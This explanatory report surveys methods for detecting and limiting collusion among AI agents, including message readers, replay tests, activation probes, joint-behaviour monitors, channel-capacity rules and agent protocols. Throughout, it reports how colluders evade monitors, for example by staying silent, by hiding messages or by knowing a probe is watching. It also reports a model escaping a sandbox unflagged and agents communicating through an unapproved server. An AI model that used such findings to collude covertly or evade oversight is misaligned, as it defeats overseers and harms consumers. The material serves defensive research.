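The simplest monitor is a person or an AI model that reads the conversation and judges whether the agents are colluding. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested AI readers on simulated committees of three to eight agents. Each committee discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between a fair option, which the evidence supported, and a worse one. In 1,000 runs, the researchers told one or more members to steer the vote to the worse option without anyone noticing. When there were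 several such members, they could also talk in private.

Two AI readers detected collusion with an AUROC of 0.97 when the record included the vote, but only 0.67 when it stopped before the vote. On the shorter record, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, they caught 10% and 25% of attempts. The scores were higher with the vote included because the votes revealed the collusion. A rule that flags any committee in which someone voted for the worse option scores 0.99 without using the discussion, but it only works after the vote, when it is too late to stop the decision.

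Mohsin and Rahman built a monitor that knew which option every member had argued for in every round, and it caught only 5% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Interpreting the discussion more accurately would not have helped much, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. Some honest members also openly favoured that option, which made colluders harder to identify. By the study's figures, about one in seven of the silent attempts succeeded, compared with 41% of all attempts.

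A monitor that reads agents' messages can also raise false alarms, or miss collusion when it has only one agent's messages. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) had an AI model read messages from simulated markets. When given every seller's messages, the model flagged 9 of the 10 markets in which nobody had set up collusion. When it had only one seller's messages from each market, it reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets, although in 40 of them that seller was colluding with another.

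Some of the nine alarms may be correct, because sellers in those markets had started talking openly about price floors without being told to. Denamganaï counts the markets as honest, but a competition authority that found such messages between rival companies probably would not. A monitor's false-alarm rate therefore depends partly on how researchers define honest behaviour.

It is also unclear how often agents talk openly about collusion that nobody asked for. Mohsin and Rahman studied the original recordings of the game in which agents check each other's code under an unworkable rule. A simple word-counting program detected collusion with an AUROC of 0.89, because the agents discussed it in their channel. Rose and colleagues ran the game again and searched the agents' verdicts and later reflections, where agents admitted to colluding in only 2 of 229 collusive rounds. The agents may have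 been more open in their messages to each other, which the search did not cover.

Some hidden messages are impossible for any reader to tell from honest ones by the text alone. Even weaker concealment can be hard to spot. In the blackjack test by Rose and colleagues, Claude Sonnet detected only 11 of 20 colluding games, even when given examples of collusion from another task.

### Replaying reworded messages

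Denamganaï instead proposes looking for collusion in the listener's reaction. If two agents have privately given a certain wording a special meaning, rephrasing the message without changing its ordinary meaning should change the partner's reaction but not an outsider's.

The monitor works from records of past conversations. It takes the full input that the suspected partner received and has another AI model reword the speaker's message to make a second version. It gives each version several times to fresh copies of the partner's model and records whether they lower, hold, raise or withdraw their price. To create the outsider, it repeats the procedure after removing the partner's private instructions, memory and notes.

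The size of a reaction is half the sum of the absolute changes in how often each action occurs. Suppose the partner lowers its price 90% of the time after the original message and 30% of the time after the reworded one, and keeps it the same the rest of the time. Its reaction is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the outsider's reaction is 0.05, the gap between the two reactions is 0.55. Copies of a model vary in their replies to identical messages, so the monitor subtracts the difference expected from chance.

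Denamganaï tested this with three sellers and three buyers in a smaller version of the double auction that Agrawal and colleagues used. Each of the five conditions had ten markets. In four conditions, two sellers worked together for a joint bonus. The last column shows how many markets the AI model flagged when it read every seller's messages.

| Condition | Gap between partner and outsider | Markets flagged by the message reader |
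|---|---|---|
| No collusion set up | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, openly stated plans | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, private convention | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| Joint bonus, private convention and stated plans | 0.48 when the two agree, 0.53 when they conflict | 9 of 10 |

The gap is large wherever the pair had a private convention and close to zero elsewhere. The 95% confidence intervals stay above 0.29 with a convention and reach at most 0.10 without one.

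The markets with openly stated plans are the closest to ordinary intent sharing. A seller in one of these markets might announce that it was keeping its price for the hour. The outsider reacted slightly to the meaning of such messages, but neither listener reacted to their wording, so the gap stayed near zero. The test can therefore detect a private channel without flagging open announcements. It does not show that the channel is harmful, and two honest agents that had developed their own shorthand might also produce a gap.

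This test cannot detect collusion through shared incentives. The pair with a joint bonus had an incentive to keep prices up together, but their messages were neutral, so the replay had no private meaning to reveal. The test also misses any signal that survives rewording. If two copies of one model share a convention because of their training, the outsider may know it too, which would shrink the gap.

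Conditions in the experiment were favourable. A script wrote the speaker's messages, the partner's instructions explained the convention, and neither agent had information about the test. The replays were reasonably faithful, since the most common replayed action matched the recorded one in 84% of the turns checked in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones. An overseer needs complete records and must be able to run the same model, but doesn't need access to its internal activity. A company that operates both agents could meet those requirements more easily than an outside authority.

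### Reading activity inside the models

As a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them. To build a probe for collusion, researchers record activations from colluding and honest agents and find the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. They then use that sum to score how suspicious new agents are.

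Rose and colleagues combine the scores of all the agents in a group. One of their methods takes the highest score. Another, for groups of four that may contain two colluders, subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the scores are 3.1, 2.7, 0.4 and 0.2, the first method gives 3.1 and the second gives 2.9 − 0.3 = 2.6.

The NARCBench researchers trained their probes on committee discussions and then applied them unchanged to the other tasks in the benchmark, a set of collusion tests. In the blackjack games, the best method for each of four models had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. But no method was best across all models and tasks, and an overseer would have to choose one before knowing the results. On a more varied group of tasks, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news, the best method caught only 38% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate.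 That group had at most 36 honest runs, so a 1% limit allowed no false alarms.

In these tests, all the colluders and none of the honest agents had received an instruction to collude. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction rather than the agent's decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused. A probe built in the way Rose and colleagues describe could not separate these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). Another published detector, AcMAS, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt from its description, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

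The researchers then trained a stronger probe whose honest examples included refusers. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But the refusers' instructions included a note that they had declined, which the probe could have detected. When the researchers removed the instructions and private messages and ran the agents' own words through the model again, the AUROC fell to 0.61. In a second task and with two other models, it fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80, so the instructions seem to explain most, but not all, of the probe's success. Removing the instructions also gives the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on, which could account for part of the drop.

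To test more fairly whether activations reveal a decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let them choose whether to collude. Of these agents, 1,802 colluded and 560 refused. A probe trained on their choices can't rely on differences in the instructions, because every agent received the same ones.

| Test | Stronger probe | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers, AUROC | 1.00 | 0.93 |
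| The same with the instruction removed, AUROC | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Whole committees before the vote, AUROC | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The free-choice probe appears to detect something about the decision itself, but is a weaker monitor. It reached 45% only after the researchers added more kinds of honest behaviour to its training, and more examples of agents joining in did not help. Its worst false alarms were on honest agents that coordinated in private. That is a serious drawback for an overseer who wants agents to share plans, because the monitor would tend to flag behaviour the overseer had approved.

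The stronger probe may still be useful when an overseer can't see an agent's instructions, for example after an attacker has secretly added new ones. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into a model, so that no instruction mentioned it. At the threshold from the earlier tests, the stronger probe flagged every run with these agents, but also 21% to 28% of honest runs. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding runs.

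The evidence is weakest for collusion that nobody instructed, the kind that a profit goal produced in the pricing experiments. When Rose and colleagues applied their five methods to the code-checking game, the best reached an AUROC of 0.73 and three were no better than chance. Mohsin and Rahman's stronger probe was also at chance on that game (0.50), while simple word counting did much better.

Collusion can also be harder to detect when agents know about the monitor. In one of Mohsin and Rahman's tests, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71% when agents learned that a monitor was reading their activations, and to 55% when colluders were also told to avoid it. False alarms also fell, and lowering the detection threshold recovered much of the loss. These agents had not been trained to defeat the monitor, so the drop could be larger with agents that had.

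### Watching joint behaviour

A monitor can also compare agents' actions with one another. The checks proposed for connected vehicles compare one car's declared plan with its movement, but collusion may be visible only when the actions of several agents are viewed together, such as when a group of bidders' bids all stay low.

Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, combined behaviour with internal activity in an auction monitor. Their agents can send each other activations directly instead of text, which is faster but leaves nothing for a message reader to read. The monitor puts each private exchange through three checks:

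- It measures how much the activations differ from those in honest exchanges.
- It compares the receiver's likely bids with those in a matched run where the private message was blocked or replaced. If the average bid would have been 40 without the message and is 30 with it, the message lowered the bid by 10. The monitor also counts other changes in the pattern of bids.
- It looks for internal features that are rare or absent in honest exchanges, mainly to help a person interpret the alarm.

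The monitor gives an exchange the highest scores only if it passes the threshold at every stage. It learns what is normal from honest exchanges and needs no examples of collusion. Its average AUROC was 0.993 for pairs of agents built on the same model and 0.854 for pairs built on different models. Both averages include some collusion in ordinary text as well as hidden collusion.

In markets with 25 to 100 bidders, the AUROC was at least 0.917, though the smallest market had only two private exchanges to judge. The comparison of bids alone separated collusive from honest exchanges perfectly at every market size, while the check for unusual activations never scored above 0.67.

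This comparison needs a matched run for each decision, which a platform that hosts all the agents could produce by rerunning the decision with the message blocked. The collusion was also easy to reproduce, because the researchers told some bidders to keep prices down, used one fixed signal, and told receivers that a private message was coming. A signal that emerged on its own might affect bids less clearly.

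When the agents belong to different companies, no overseer is likely to have access to all the models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a monitor for this situation that uses only the agents' messages, their tool calls, and the timing of both. Suppose several companies' agents bid for contracts on a shared platform. The monitor would estimate whether, over many rounds, the content of one agent's bids predicts who wins. It would also shuffle the agents' names in the records and check whether the real pattern of winners stands out from the shuffled ones. A program would combine these results with unusual wording, timing and tool use into one score, using honest runs to set the threshold.

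Ghanem has not yet measured how well this works; the performance figures in the paper are placeholders. The paper does, however, work out a limit that applies to any monitor with the same evidence:

share of collusion caught ≤ a + δ

Here a is the false-alarm rate and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how different collusive and honest records are. It is the largest difference, over all sets of possible records, between a set's probability under collusion and its probability under honest behaviour. If δ is 0.05, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% can catch at most 6% of collusion, however it analyses the record. Catching more at the same false-alarm rate requires more evidence, such as another company's logs or a chance to replay its agents' decisions.

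Joint behaviour also has innocent causes. Two sellers may raise their prices in the same hour because their supplier did, or because they run on the same model and reason alike. Agents that share plans for a good reason, like the two cars in a merge, will also act together. A monitor that looked only for coordinated actions would flag all of these cases. Kaur and colleagues' method helps because it compares bids made with the message and with it blocked, which tests whether the message changed the bid and in which direction.

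### How many alarms would be correct

In most of these tests, collusive runs make up a large share of the total. In real use they might be rare, and then even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 exchange in 1,000 is collusive, and that an overseer uses a monitor with the free-choice probe's results, catching 45% of collusion with 1% false alarms. Out of 100,000 exchanges:

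- 100 are collusive, and the monitor flags 45 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the monitor flags 999 of them.

The overseer receives 1,044 alarms, of which 45, or about 4%, are correct. The other 55 collusive exchanges pass unnoticed.

With a stricter threshold, the probe raises fewer false alarms but misses more collusion. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same probe caught 24% of attempts. The overseer would then receive about 124 alarms, of which 24 (19%) would be correct, and would miss 76 of the 100 collusive exchanges.

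Another option is to check every flagged exchange with a second monitor. If it also had a 45% detection rate and 1% false alarms, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 20 collusive and 10 honest exchanges would remain flagged, so two alarms in three would be correct. But the mistakes may well be related, since honest agents with a private channel could set off false alarms in both a probe and a replay test. Nobody has yet tested the two together on the same agents.

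The result also depends heavily on how common collusion is. If 1 exchange in 10 were collusive, the monitor would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 900 false ones, so 83% of its alarms would be correct. A monitor could therefore be more useful where an overseer already has reason to suspect collusion, such as in a market whose prices have risen without explanation.

A monitor's threshold may not carry over to new situations. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their stronger probe between committee votes and code reviews, a threshold meant to give a 1% false alarm rate gave 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. At 4%, the monitor in the example would raise about four times as many false alarms, and around 1% of its alarms would be correct. An overseer can reset the threshold using exchanges from the new task if it can be confident that they are honest.

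### Why monitoring may get harder

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its written reasoning and its actions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well such monitoring works on new models before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to determine what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

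AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that several of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some have weakened faster than they expected.

Models can now do more without writing down their reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about 6 minutes. An agent that can plan this much without writing anything could also decide to collude without leaving a trace in its written reasoning. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their written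 reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

AISI also told models to break out of simulated closed environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped without an alarm in about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. These tests involved single agents, so they don't measure collusion directly, but an overseer watching a group would rely on the same kinds of evidence.

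There is also evidence that monitoring still works fairly well. Rein (2026) judges in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misconduct from human reviewers, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning and logs. In one case Rein cites, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

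Rein worries most that agents may learn to tamper with this evidence, and he argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display it as critical security infrastructure. The attempts at falsification during the July incident were obvious. More skilful ones would undermine message reading and replay in particular, because both start from the recorded messages.

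## Channel rules that could keep the benefit and limit the risk

Besides monitoring the messages that a channel lets through, an overseer can set rules for the channel itself, such as which messages agents may send, how far ahead they may share their plans, and who receives the messages. Each rule makes some kinds of collusion harder, but nearly all of them also make intent sharing less useful to honest agents.

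### Bits per minute in three channels

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The table shows how many bits an agent can send in a minute through each of three channels. The aircraft sends one collision avoidance message a second. The car sends the 51-byte plan message that Wang and colleagues tested, ten times a second. The text agent writes 500 characters every ten seconds.

| Channel | Bits sent per minute | Bits the sender can choose |
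|---|---|---|
| Climb or descend | 60 × 112 = 6,720 | 60 × 1 = 60 |
| Vehicle plan | 600 × 408 = 244,800 | 600 × 32 = 19,200 |
| Free text | 6 × 4,000 = 24,000 | about 3,000 |

The last column leaves out anything the format fixes in advance, such as addresses. The car's figure is based on an assumed plan of four limits (lowest and highest speed, lowest and highest acceleration), each with 256 possible values, or 8 bits. English text carries roughly one bit per character, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before them.

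By this count the car has more room than the text agent, but only the text agent could propose a price rise directly. Two cars would first have to agree on a private code, and their plans would still have to match their movements. A fixed vocabulary therefore hinders collusion mostly because it leaves agents without a ready-made language for it. It works less well when they already share a code, as the spectrum bidders did with the FCC's market numbers.

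Stricter rules can reduce the capacity of these channels considerably. If an aircraft may reverse its direction at most once in the minute, it can send only 120 different sequences of messages, because there are two starting directions, each with either no reversal or one at any of the 59 later messages. The choice of sequence can then carry about 7 bits instead of 60.

A car that sent its plan once a second, with 16 possible values per limit, could send 960 bits a minute. The limits would be less precise, because a truthful car has to round them outwards. If each step covers 2.5 metres per second, rounding can raise the declared top speed by almost that much, so the waiting car may have to allow for another 10 metres of travel over the 4.2 seconds it needs to merge. With 256 values over the same range, the extra distance is under 0.7 metres.

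### Where a small channel stops helping

One bit can avert a collision, and one bit can also tell a rival to hold its price. In the pricing game with d = 0.7, raising a seller's confidence in its rival from 50% to 80% was enough to make it raise its price. A signal that is right 80% of the time does this, and the standard formula for the information in such a signal gives

1 + 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.28 bits.

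So about a quarter of a bit can be enough to change a seller's decision, provided that both sides know what the signal means.

Complicated plans take far more bits to send than simple signals. Naming one of the 493 spectrum markets takes nine bits, while a 10,000-character program takes 80,000, which would take 22 hours to send at 60 bits a minute. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed finished tools and stolen credentials to each other, which would have been very slow over such a channel.

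The earlier experiments are consistent with this. One word per agent was enough for the four-player stag hunt, but human sellers did much better with free conversation when they differed from each other and so had more to settle.

Computer security has an older version of this problem. In 1985 the US Department of Defense published criteria for computers that hold both secret and less secret data, including *A Guideline on Covert Channels*. A covert channel is any way for a program to pass on information in violation of the system's security policy. In a storage channel, one program changes something that another can read, such as whether a file exists. In a timing channel, one program slows the machine down in a pattern that another can measure.

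The guideline sets three levels:

- Above 100 bits per second, about the speed of a computer terminal at the time, a covert channel counts as high-capacity, and a system with secrets to protect should not contain one.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings, because closing it could slow the whole system too much.
- Wherever possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that may exceed 1 bit in ten seconds.

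These limits are suited to slowing the theft of documents. A page of 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, leaks in four minutes at 100 bits per second but takes almost seven hours at 1 bit per second. The limits don't prevent price agreements, because sellers that change prices weekly could exchange 604,800 bits between changes at the "acceptable" rate of 1 bit per second, and they need only one bit to coordinate. The advice to record the use of channels that can't be closed applies better to price agreements.

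### What the other rules cost

A fixed vocabulary leaves out whatever its designers did not expect to matter. TCAS had no message for "my crew is following the controller", information the Boeing's system needed over Überlingen. But software can reject any message outside the vocabulary at once, without interpreting what the sender meant.

A short time horizon keeps agents from announcing more of their plans than safety requires. A merge takes a few seconds, so a car doesn't need to announce what it will do in an hour. In the M-14 simulation, though, cutting the horizon from ten seconds to five took away 0.9 seconds in which the waiting driver could have used a safe gap. The right limit for sellers depends on how often they change their prices, since an hour's notice is enough for programs that reprice hourly to coordinate. Even a horizon of zero lets sellers share current prices, which seems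 to have been enough for coordination in the Danish concrete market.

If agents must broadcast every message, they can't promise one thing to a partner and another to everyone else. A broadcast request can still name the car it is meant for. But a broadcast price plan also reaches every possible member of a cartel. Broadcasting protects third parties only if they can understand the message and act on it. A driver who hears that a car will speed up can brake, but renters could do little in response to U-Haul's earnings call.

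The overseer can receive a copy of each message when the agents do, or hold the message until it has checked it. Holding is dangerous in the merge at 87 metres, where a one-second check would take longer than the 0.7 seconds the waiting car has to spare. A price announcement could wait a day without endangering anyone. Copying causes no delay, but the overseer will usually read the copies too late to prevent harm, and copies of cars' plans reveal where people are driving.

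Binding declarations give the receiver something to rely on, but a car bound to hold its speed would endanger a pedestrian who stepped out. The rule can avoid this by binding in only one direction. A car that has let another merge ahead, for example, may promise not to accelerate and remain free to brake. Direction also matters in markets. A binding maximum price, like the one the container lines accepted, protects buyers if it is low enough, but a binding minimum would help a cartel by assuring rivals that none of them would undercut the others.

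Comparing agents' announced plans with their actions catches errors and lies, as conformance checks on drones are meant to do. It doesn't catch a cartel member that announces a high price and then charges it. Publishing the results could help the cartel by quickly showing which members had cheated. In a market, the results should probably go only to the overseer, though on a road nearby cars need them too.

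Verified identity stops one agent from posing as another, or as several. But it also lets colluders see whom to reward and whom to punish, which is why the FCC hid bidders' names in 2008. The short-lived certificates used in connected cars could be a compromise. Nearby cars can check that a sender is genuine but can't track it, while an authority that can link the certificates can still trace a pattern of messages back to one car or fleet.

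A lasting log is the only one of these measures that could expose the taxi fleet whose cars yield to each other and never to outsiders, because each of the fleet's messages looks innocent on its own. The log would need little storage, since the car in the table sends about 31 kilobytes a minute, or 44 megabytes if it drives for 24 hours. Privacy is a bigger problem. Agents also shouldn't be able to read the log freely, or they could use it as another message board.

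All these rules are much less useful if agents can reach each other some other way. OpenAI's agents had no approved channel during the ExploitGym test, so they communicated through a software download server. Closing such routes takes away tools that honest agents need, and some routes can't be closed, since sellers can see each other's prices and drivers can see each other's cars. Restricting communication too much can also backfire. In Cahyono's experiment, the agents began accepting unverified work because the channel was too narrow for the evidence.

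### Public rules and fines for AI sellers

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests whether outside rules can stop AI sellers from dividing a market. It uses a Cournot market, in which sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two sellers can each make two goods, and each makes one of them more cheaply than the other seller does. The sellers cannot message each other.

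In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, the earlier experiment that the study builds on, two sellers can raise prices and profits by splitting the market instead of competing. The price of each good is 100 minus half its total output, and a unit costs one seller 40 to make and the other 50. If they compete, they produce about 73 units of each good, the price is 63.3, and each seller earns 1,444 per round. If each makes only the good it can make for less, output of each good falls to 60, the price rises to 70, and each seller earns 1,800.

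The study compared three conditions, with 90 runs each. In the first, the agents were told only to pursue profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion. In the third, a program checked the public results of each round for warning signs, such as one seller dominating the market for a good, and could then warn, fine, or suspend a seller. A published document listed every rule and penalty in advance, both sellers received a notice of their standing each round, and a log that nobody could alter recorded every step.

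The reasoning behind the fines is a simple inequality:

p × S ≥ π_C − π_N

Here p is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from that penalty, and the right-hand side is the extra profit from colluding, which is 356 per round with the figures above. The lowest fine takes 35% of a round's profit, or 630 out of 1,800. If a seller risked that fine in every round, a 57% chance of being caught would deter it. With the next fine, which takes 75%, a 27% chance would be enough.

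| Condition | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Profit goal only | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Monitoring, fines and public log | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. The fines reduced market division for all six combinations of models, but not by deterrence alone. The program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and 81 of the 90 runs drew at least one penalty or warning, so most sellers seem to have tested the rules or run into them before changing course.

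It is less certain whether customers gained. The study measures collusion by how far each seller specialises and how much one seller dominates each good, and the program that issued the fines used the same measures. If both sellers had instead gradually cut their competitive output of both goods by 18%, the price would have risen to 70 and each would have earned about 1,580, but neither measure would have changed. Profits did fall by 16% from the first condition, but presumably partly because of the fines themselves.

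It is also unclear how often the program would fine honest sellers, because the study had no group that was known to compete. The researchers chose thresholds meant to keep such errors rare. They propose testing larger markets and sellers that can talk to each other next. The second test matters more here, because sellers that can talk could plan ways to evade a detector that uses only output.

### Shorter and reworded messages

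Evidence on limiting the messages themselves is mixed. Agrawal's auction combined a five-character limit with a warning, so the effect of the limit alone is unknown. Cooper and Kühn's players made no credible threats when they could only choose messages from a set menu, which is some evidence in favor of a fixed vocabulary, at least among people.

A program could also reword each message before delivery, keeping only its ordinary meaning. Denamganaï's replay test suggests that this would disrupt private conventions, because the partner reacted differently once the wording changed. In a 2023 study of single models that hide information in their own reasoning, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt found that rewording could, under the right conditions, limit the best hiding schemes they built to 3 bits of hidden information per kilobyte of text. For the text agent in the first table, that would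 leave about 9 bits a minute. This would severely restrict agents secretly planning to break into a company, but they could still pass a simple signal such as "hold your price".

Rewording also leaves openly stated plans intact, as it is meant to. It can damage messages that depend on exact wording, such as code or an address. If the rewording program leaves numbers unchanged, agents can still hide messages in their last digits.

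### Diverse agents with few ways to talk

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that designers can avoid collusion even among AI systems far more capable than people. He makes the same case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He has in mind systems that answer questions, with some proposing solutions and others looking for flaws and deception. A common objection is that the systems would all collude against their users, so using one to check another would be worthless.

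Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions that designers control. It is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and interact repeatedly. It becomes harder when there are many systems with different training, knowledge and goals, when information flows only along a few chosen paths, and when each system decides once without seeing what the others did. In the pricing game, too, a seller undercuts if there is only one round, because it has no future profit to protect.

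His case also assumes that a single defector can spoil the plan. Suppose ten critics examine a deceptive answer and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If they are copies that all decide alike, the chance stays at 20%.

The main reply is that very capable systems may not need a channel. Each could work out how the others are likely to reason, and cooperate if it expects them to cooperate too. People could not join this cooperation, because they can't predict the systems nearly as well as the systems predict each other. Other critics add that language models share more background than Drexler's design assumes, because they learn from much the same text. They also argue that nobody can restrict what models contact when they work on the open internet.

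Drexler answers that he claims only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. He would treat several copies of a model as one source of information, and he notes that even copies can't coordinate on facts that only one of them has learned if they can't exchange messages. This seems right, but whoever builds a system must still show that its particular arrangement prevents collusion.

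Current evidence supports parts of both positions. Pricing agents have kept prices high without communicating, though the effect almost vanished with five sellers. In the Cournot experiment, pairs built on different companies' models divided the market about as much as pairs built on the same model, so using models from different developers does not provide enough diversity by itself. But both sellers in those pairs had the same role and goal, whereas the critic systems Drexler proposes would have reasons to expose the systems they check.

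Restricting communication has its own dangers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, treats communication as one of the basic abilities agents need to cooperate. Hammond's 2025 survey lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three main ways groups of agents fail. A rule that bans all communication to prevent collusion can cause the other two. Agents did worse without messages in both the two-aircraft game and Piatti's fishing simulation. Drexler's design mostly avoids this problem because his systems answer questions, whereas cars and aircraft have to coordinate their movements in a shared space.

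### What agent protocols specify

Many AI agents now communicate through two open standards. Agent2Agent (A2A) covers agents that hand work to each other, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers agents that use tools and data. Google released A2A in April 2025, and its first stable version came out in March 2026. More than 150 organisations support it.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes a protocol in which an agent sees a card with another agent's name, skills and address, and can follow a task through states such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". This is state sharing with a fixed vocabulary of nine terms. The protocol also supports negotiation, since an agent can ask for more input or refuse a task.

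The A2A protocol has no dedicated place for intent sharing. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents can work together without sharing their "internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". An agent that wants to announce a plan has to put it in a message, which may contain text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data, and so can carry far more information than a two-bit signal.

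The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* presents signed agent cards as a way to verify an agent's identity. Ghumare makes the narrower claim that a valid signature shows nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it. The receiver must still decide whether to trust that holder, and there is no standard registry to consult. Signing is also optional, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide by the software vendor API7.

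One A2A rule addresses the kind of mistake the agent made in July when it took a peer's "GO" for permission. A task that needs approval enters a state called "authorisation required", and an agent must not treat that state as authorisation for anything. Approval given at one point in a task also does not automatically cover later steps. The rule could not have restrained the July agents, because they were not using an approved channel.

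Records remain patchy. An operator can trace each A2A task by its identifier, but a request may pass through several agents and tools, and each layer keeps its own record. The API7 guide suggests logging request numbers and status information but omitting sensitive task content by default. This protects customers' data, but it also means an investigator could establish when two sellers' agents had talked without learning what they had agreed.

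In July 2026, MCP dropped sessions, and each request now carries its own protocol details (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Clients "SHOULD" identify themselves on every request, but they are not required to. A server that has to remember something between requests gives the agent a reference, which the agent sends back later. If two agents obtained the same reference and the server did not check who was sending it, they might be able to use it to leave each other notes.

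The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now lets tools supply small interactive screens, and any action started from one goes through the same audit and consent steps as a direct request, according to the project's announcement, *2026-07-28 Release Candidate* (2026). noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* reports that the revision also begins to phase out MCP's built-in logging feature over twelve months. That feature sends diagnostic messages from a tool to the agent's software, so operators can still keep their own audit logs without it.

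Work on shared rules for identity is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) invited comments until April on how to identify, authorise and audit agents, and on non-repudiation, which prevents a sender from later denying what it did. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the project would look at logs that trace an action to an agent and then to the person who authorised that agent. The project would mostly adapt existing login and permission standards.

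Such logs would help an overseer find out who did what, but they would not limit what agents may tell each other. A company's log of its own agents also won't reveal a pattern that spans several companies. Stricter rules are possible within A2A, because it allows extensions and a message can consist entirely of structured data. An industry could define a plan message that has a fixed vocabulary and covers only the near future, and have a gateway reject free text between agents that don't need it.
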